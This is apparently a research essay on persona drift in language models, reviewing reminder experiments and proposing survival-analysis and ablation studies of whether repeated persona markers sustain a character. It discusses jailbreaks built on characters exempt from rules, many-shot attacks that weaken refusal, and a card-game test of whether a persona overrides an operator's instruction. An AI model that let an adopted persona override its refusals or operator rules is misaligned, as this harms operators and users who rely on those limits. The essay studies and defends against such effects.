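For their experiment with simulated ADHD students, Leins and colleagues used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each student had strong or moderate symptoms and told a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, and the student wrote half the turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total score of 0 to 54.

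The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first was two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt, without describing it. The second repeated the full persona description. The third was an instruction from another model, which compared the latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote what the student should show more or less of. Some reminders came at fixed times, and others only after the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

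| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period from the second rating onward, when reminders could begin to have an effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per rating during this period. Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders at fixed times.

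Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, so self-reinforcement of its text cannot explain the benefit. A reminder can also work without describing the character, which gives some reason to think a marker containing only a name could work. But the short reminder had no significant effect on the student with moderate symptoms.

The benefit of each reminder was brief. With full-persona reminders at fixed times, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over intervals that did not. With the short reminder, the changes were −0.6 and −4.8. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline early in the conversation. Still, the replies the model wrote with the help of a reminder stayed in its context but did not stop the persona from fading afterwards. If in-character text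 strongly sustained the persona, the benefit should have lasted longer.

In separate runs, Leins and colleagues gave five reminders at fixed times instead of three. The average decline per rating shrank from 2.19 to 2.12 points with the full persona, and from 2.66 to 2.40 with the short reminder. The extra reminders made little difference, at least over 28 turns.

The specific instructions worked far better, but they aren't much like a persona marker. They contained new information about the current conversation, and their author saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms the researchers used to measure success. The model may have learned from them how to score well on the questionnaire without playing the student better in other ways. If the ranking does reflect how informative each reminder was, a bare name is probably closest to the short reminder.

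### Do reminders stop drift or only reduce it?

The personas in that experiment were still fading at turn 28. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off in a different setting. They had three models play customers of shops and airlines, and measured how far each model's token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the customers stuck to their profiles and goals rose by 16% to 27%.

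In a second task, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user kept asking for changes that would break them. To study how drift develops, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the difference from GPT-4.1 at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and drift settles at $-a/b$. By this estimate, reminders lowered the level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for the 70B version, from 14.8 to 15.7.

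Random variation around a fixed average is enough to produce a negative $b$, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force that pulls the model back toward its goal. If each turn's drift is independent of the last, a high value will usually come before a lower one, and $b$ will be about −1. The estimate for the 70B model without reminders was −1.05.

The equation can be rewritten as $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b) D_t$, where $1+b$ is the momentum. For the 70B model, the momentum was about −0.05, which is practically zero. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only eight turns, and following formatting rules is not the same as playing a character. Still, it gives no sign of the momentum that the hypothesis requires.

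Even constant reminders don't guarantee a stable persona. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, reminded models of their role at every step and regenerated replies in which the model forgot it. The models still often contradicted their personas. Further training that rewarded consistency reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

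*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports better role-play over 100 turns with a regularly refreshed summary of the persona than with a fixed prompt. The system also stores and retrieves memories of earlier conversations, so the refreshed summary may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Reminders that strengthen refusal

Reminders can also work against a jailbroken persona. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) added text before and after the user's message to remind the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. They tested this on 580 combinations of a jailbreak and a harmful request. All but one of the 58 jailbreaks involved a character who was exempt from the usual rules.

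| Model | Harmful answers without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna, whose developers had not focused on safety in training, benefited least from the reminder in relative terms. Xie and colleagues conclude that the reminder helps mainly when a model has already learned the values it refers to. The same may be true of persona markers, and models have had little training on an invented name like "Captain Saltbeard".

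These were single requests to models from 2023, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) still uses the technique, applying it to 17 models that had violated safety rules in more than 80% of the original tests.

Xie and colleagues also compared jailbreaks by features such as length, tone and use of fictional scenarios, but did not compare jailbreaks with and without forced self-repetition.

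### A harmless version of the missing experiment

An experiment on forced self-repetition can use harmless requests instead of dangerous ones. Suppose Captain Saltbeard's description says that he loves card games, but the operator has told the model to decline all questions about them. If a user then asks for the rules of poker, playing the character conflicts with the operator's instruction. If a marker makes the model more likely to answer, it has weakened the model's tendency to decline, which stands in here for refusing a dangerous request.

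The operator's rule is an imperfect stand-in for a trained refusal. It is text at the top of the context, so it may fade along with the persona, whereas a trained refusal is part of the model's weights. Researchers could get a closer match by first training a small open model to decline questions about card games, but a few hours of training on one topic may produce a much more fragile refusal than a developer's full safety training does.

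The user's messages should be the same in every condition, and the test questions should go into separate copies of the conversation, as in the 100-round experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. These are the conditions that would separate the main explanations:

| Condition | What each round contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | Nothing extra | How quickly the persona fades by itself |
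| Self-written marker | The model signs its reply "Captain Saltbeard" | The full effect of forced self-repetition |
| Latest copy only | The same signature, but the software removes older ones | Whether earlier copies matter |
| Outside marker | The name appears at the end of the user's message | Whether the marker has to be in the model's own turn |
| Neutral label | The model signs its reply "End of message" | Whether any repeated label has the same effect |
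| Varied wording | The model describes the character in new words | Whether new information works better than exact copies |
| Filler | Unrelated text as long as the description | Whether extra length is enough |

The most important comparison is between keeping in the context every marker the model has written and keeping only the latest one. If the persona lasts equally long in both conditions, the marker works as a reminder. If it lasts longer when the old markers remain, the accumulated copies have an effect of their own.

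However, removing old signatures would leave an instruction to sign every reply above a long list of unsigned replies, which might lead the model to ignore the instruction. The software could avoid this by leaving out the instruction in both conditions and adding the signatures itself.

The signature can be inserted into the model's earlier replies instead of being generated by the model, because those replies affect the model only through its context. The next reply has the same probabilities whoever wrote the signature. An outside marker therefore has to appear somewhere other than the model's replies, such as in the user's message, or there would be no difference to test.

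Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that a long context can weaken refusal by itself, so every condition needs the same total length. A five-token signature adds only 150 tokens over 30 replies, but a 40-token description adds 1,200. Matching the markers' length isn't enough, because a marker could also make the rest of the model's reply longer or shorter.

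To measure the persona, researchers could use the tests that Abdulhai and colleagues developed. The simplest has a judge model compare each reply with the persona description:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the description, $r_t$ is the reply in round $t$, $T$ is the number of replies, and $J$ is 1 if the reply is consistent with the description and 0 otherwise. Of the other two tests, one looks for contradictions between replies and the other asks questions about the character's beliefs. In all three, the judge should see the replies with the markers removed, because it might otherwise credit a reply for the signature when the rest is ordinary assistant prose.

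### Calculating how long a persona lasts

An average score gives little information about when a persona fades. A model scores 0.5 whether it stays in character for only the first 15 of 30 replies or breaks character in every second reply.

Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, can tell these apart. Here the event is the first reply that is out of character. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used this approach to study when nine models gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user. The chance of the event at turn $u$, given that it has not happened yet, is the hazard $h_u$. The chance that the event has still not happened after turn $t$ is

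$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} (1 - h_u)$$

If a model has a 5% chance per turn of leaving character, the probability that it is still in character after 20 turns is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If a reminder lowers the chance per turn to 4%, that probability rises to $0.96^{20}$, or 44%. An experiment would need about 540 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level.

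Even a reliable difference at turn 20 would not show that copies reinforce each other. Suppose a reminder lowers the hazard from 5% to a constant 4%. Self-reinforcement might instead leave it at 5% on the first turn and then multiply it by 0.975 with each new copy, so that it falls to 3.1% by turn 20. The two have almost the same survival at that point:

| Turn | No marker (constant 5%) | Reminder (constant 4%) | Self-reinforcement (5%, then falling) |
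|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| 20 | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| 40 | 13% | 20% | 27% |

The reminder is ahead at turn 10, and self-reinforcement is ahead at turn 40. So an experiment has to measure the risk at each turn, preferably over a long conversation.

One way to do this is to extend the model that Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used for a different task:

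$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \alpha_t + \beta M + \gamma M \ln(1+c_t)$$

Here $M$ is 1 in conversations with a marker and 0 in the others, $c_t$ is the number of earlier copies in the context, and $\alpha_t$ lets the baseline risk vary by turn. A simple reminder would make $\beta$ negative and leave $\gamma$ near zero. Self-reinforcement would make $\gamma$ negative, so each copy would reduce the risk further.

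Errors by the judge can distort these results. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of in-character replies, a model that never leaves character has a 67% chance of getting through 20 turns without a recorded failure. Counting a failure only after two rejected replies in a row would reduce these false alarms to less than 1% of conversations, if the judge's errors are independent. A model can also slip once and then go back to talking like a pirate, so researchers should report how many replies are in character as well as when the first failure occurs.

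### How a mixture can look like self-reinforcement

A falling hazard is not enough to prove that copies reinforce a persona. It can also fall because the least stable conversations fail first.

Suppose a marker has no effect in 1,000 conversations. In 500 of them, the character suits the model well, and the risk of leaving it is 2% on every turn. In the other 500, the risk is 8%. The average risk on the first turn is therefore 5%. After 19 turns, about 341 conversations in the first group and 103 in the second are still in character. On turn 20, the model leaves the character in about 15 of these 444 conversations, or 3.4%.

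The measured risk has dropped from 5% to 3.4%, although it has not changed in any single conversation. About 43% of the conversations survive past turn 20. Both figures are close to those in the self-reinforcement example, so someone looking only at the average curve could easily confuse the two cases.

Real data show this kind of mixing. Bogdanov and colleagues gave eight models a harmless test of commitment, in which an agent could take one marshmallow at any time or wait 20 steps for two. Over 84,540 runs, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step. Of those left, an average of about 0.7% took it at each later step. This drop doesn't establish that waiting makes an agent more committed to waiting, because mixing can also produce it.

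But the models differed widely. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly constant risk of giving in. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often gave in right at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of higher risk later on. The odds of giving in at a given step were also 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for those with an adult persona. Part of the early drop in average risk therefore occurs because the agents most prone to giving in leave the group early.

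A similar problem may affect a finding by Li, Krishnan and Padman. They report that sudden changes in the user's messages made models more likely to abandon a correct answer, while a large total amount of change over a conversation made them less likely to. They suggest that models adapt. However, models that have kept a correct answer through many changes may have had easier questions or been less prone to change their answers. The researchers checked the result with a second type of statistical model, based on summaries of whole conversations, but longer conversations also have more time to accumulate change.

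Including the model and the character in the analysis would help. So would comparing the results with the condition without a marker, which should contain much the same mixture of conversations. Neither step would fully solve the problem, because a marker might help only certain conversations and so change which ones survive.

A better solution is to set the number of copies directly. Researchers could take finished conversations without markers, including those in which the persona had already faded, and cut each one after 20 replies. They could then make versions with 0, 1, 5 or 20 signatures, keeping the most recent one in every version that has any, and pad the versions to equal length with neutral text. The model would write the next reply to each version. Since every conversation appears in every version, differences between versions cannot come from unstable conversations dropping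 out.

Editing the histories would measure how the copies affect one reply at a time, not a whole conversation. If the signatures had also changed what the model wrote in rounds 2 to 20, the edited histories would miss that part of the effect. Measuring how much it adds would still require the full conversations.

### Switching off the copying heads

If extra copies do help, the next step is to find out whether induction heads are responsible. These attention heads match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. In an open model, researchers could switch them off and repeat the test with edited histories. The software inserts the signatures, so they would remain in the context even if the model could no longer copy them.

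Switching off heads can make a model worse at playing any character, so the important quantity is the change in the *benefit* of extra copies:

$$\Delta = (q_{20} - q_1)_{\text{intact}} - (q_{20} - q_1)_{\text{ablated}}$$

where $q_c$ is the share of next replies that are in character with $c$ signatures in the context. Suppose going from 1 signature to 20 raises this share from 50% to 62% in the intact model, and from 44% to 47% without the induction heads. The copies were worth 12 percentage points before and are worth 3 now, so $\Delta$ is 9 points. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers should leave most of the 12 points in place. If it doesn't, the loss probably comes from general damage.

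If the benefit survives without induction heads, the copies must work in some other way. For example, the model might treat each duplicate as new evidence about who is speaking. Switching off the token-level and concept-level heads separately would also be worthwhile.

The same comparison would work for the questions about card games. Extra signatures might make the model more likely to sound like Captain Saltbeard but no more likely to explain poker. In that case, repetition would have strengthened the persona without weakening the refusal.
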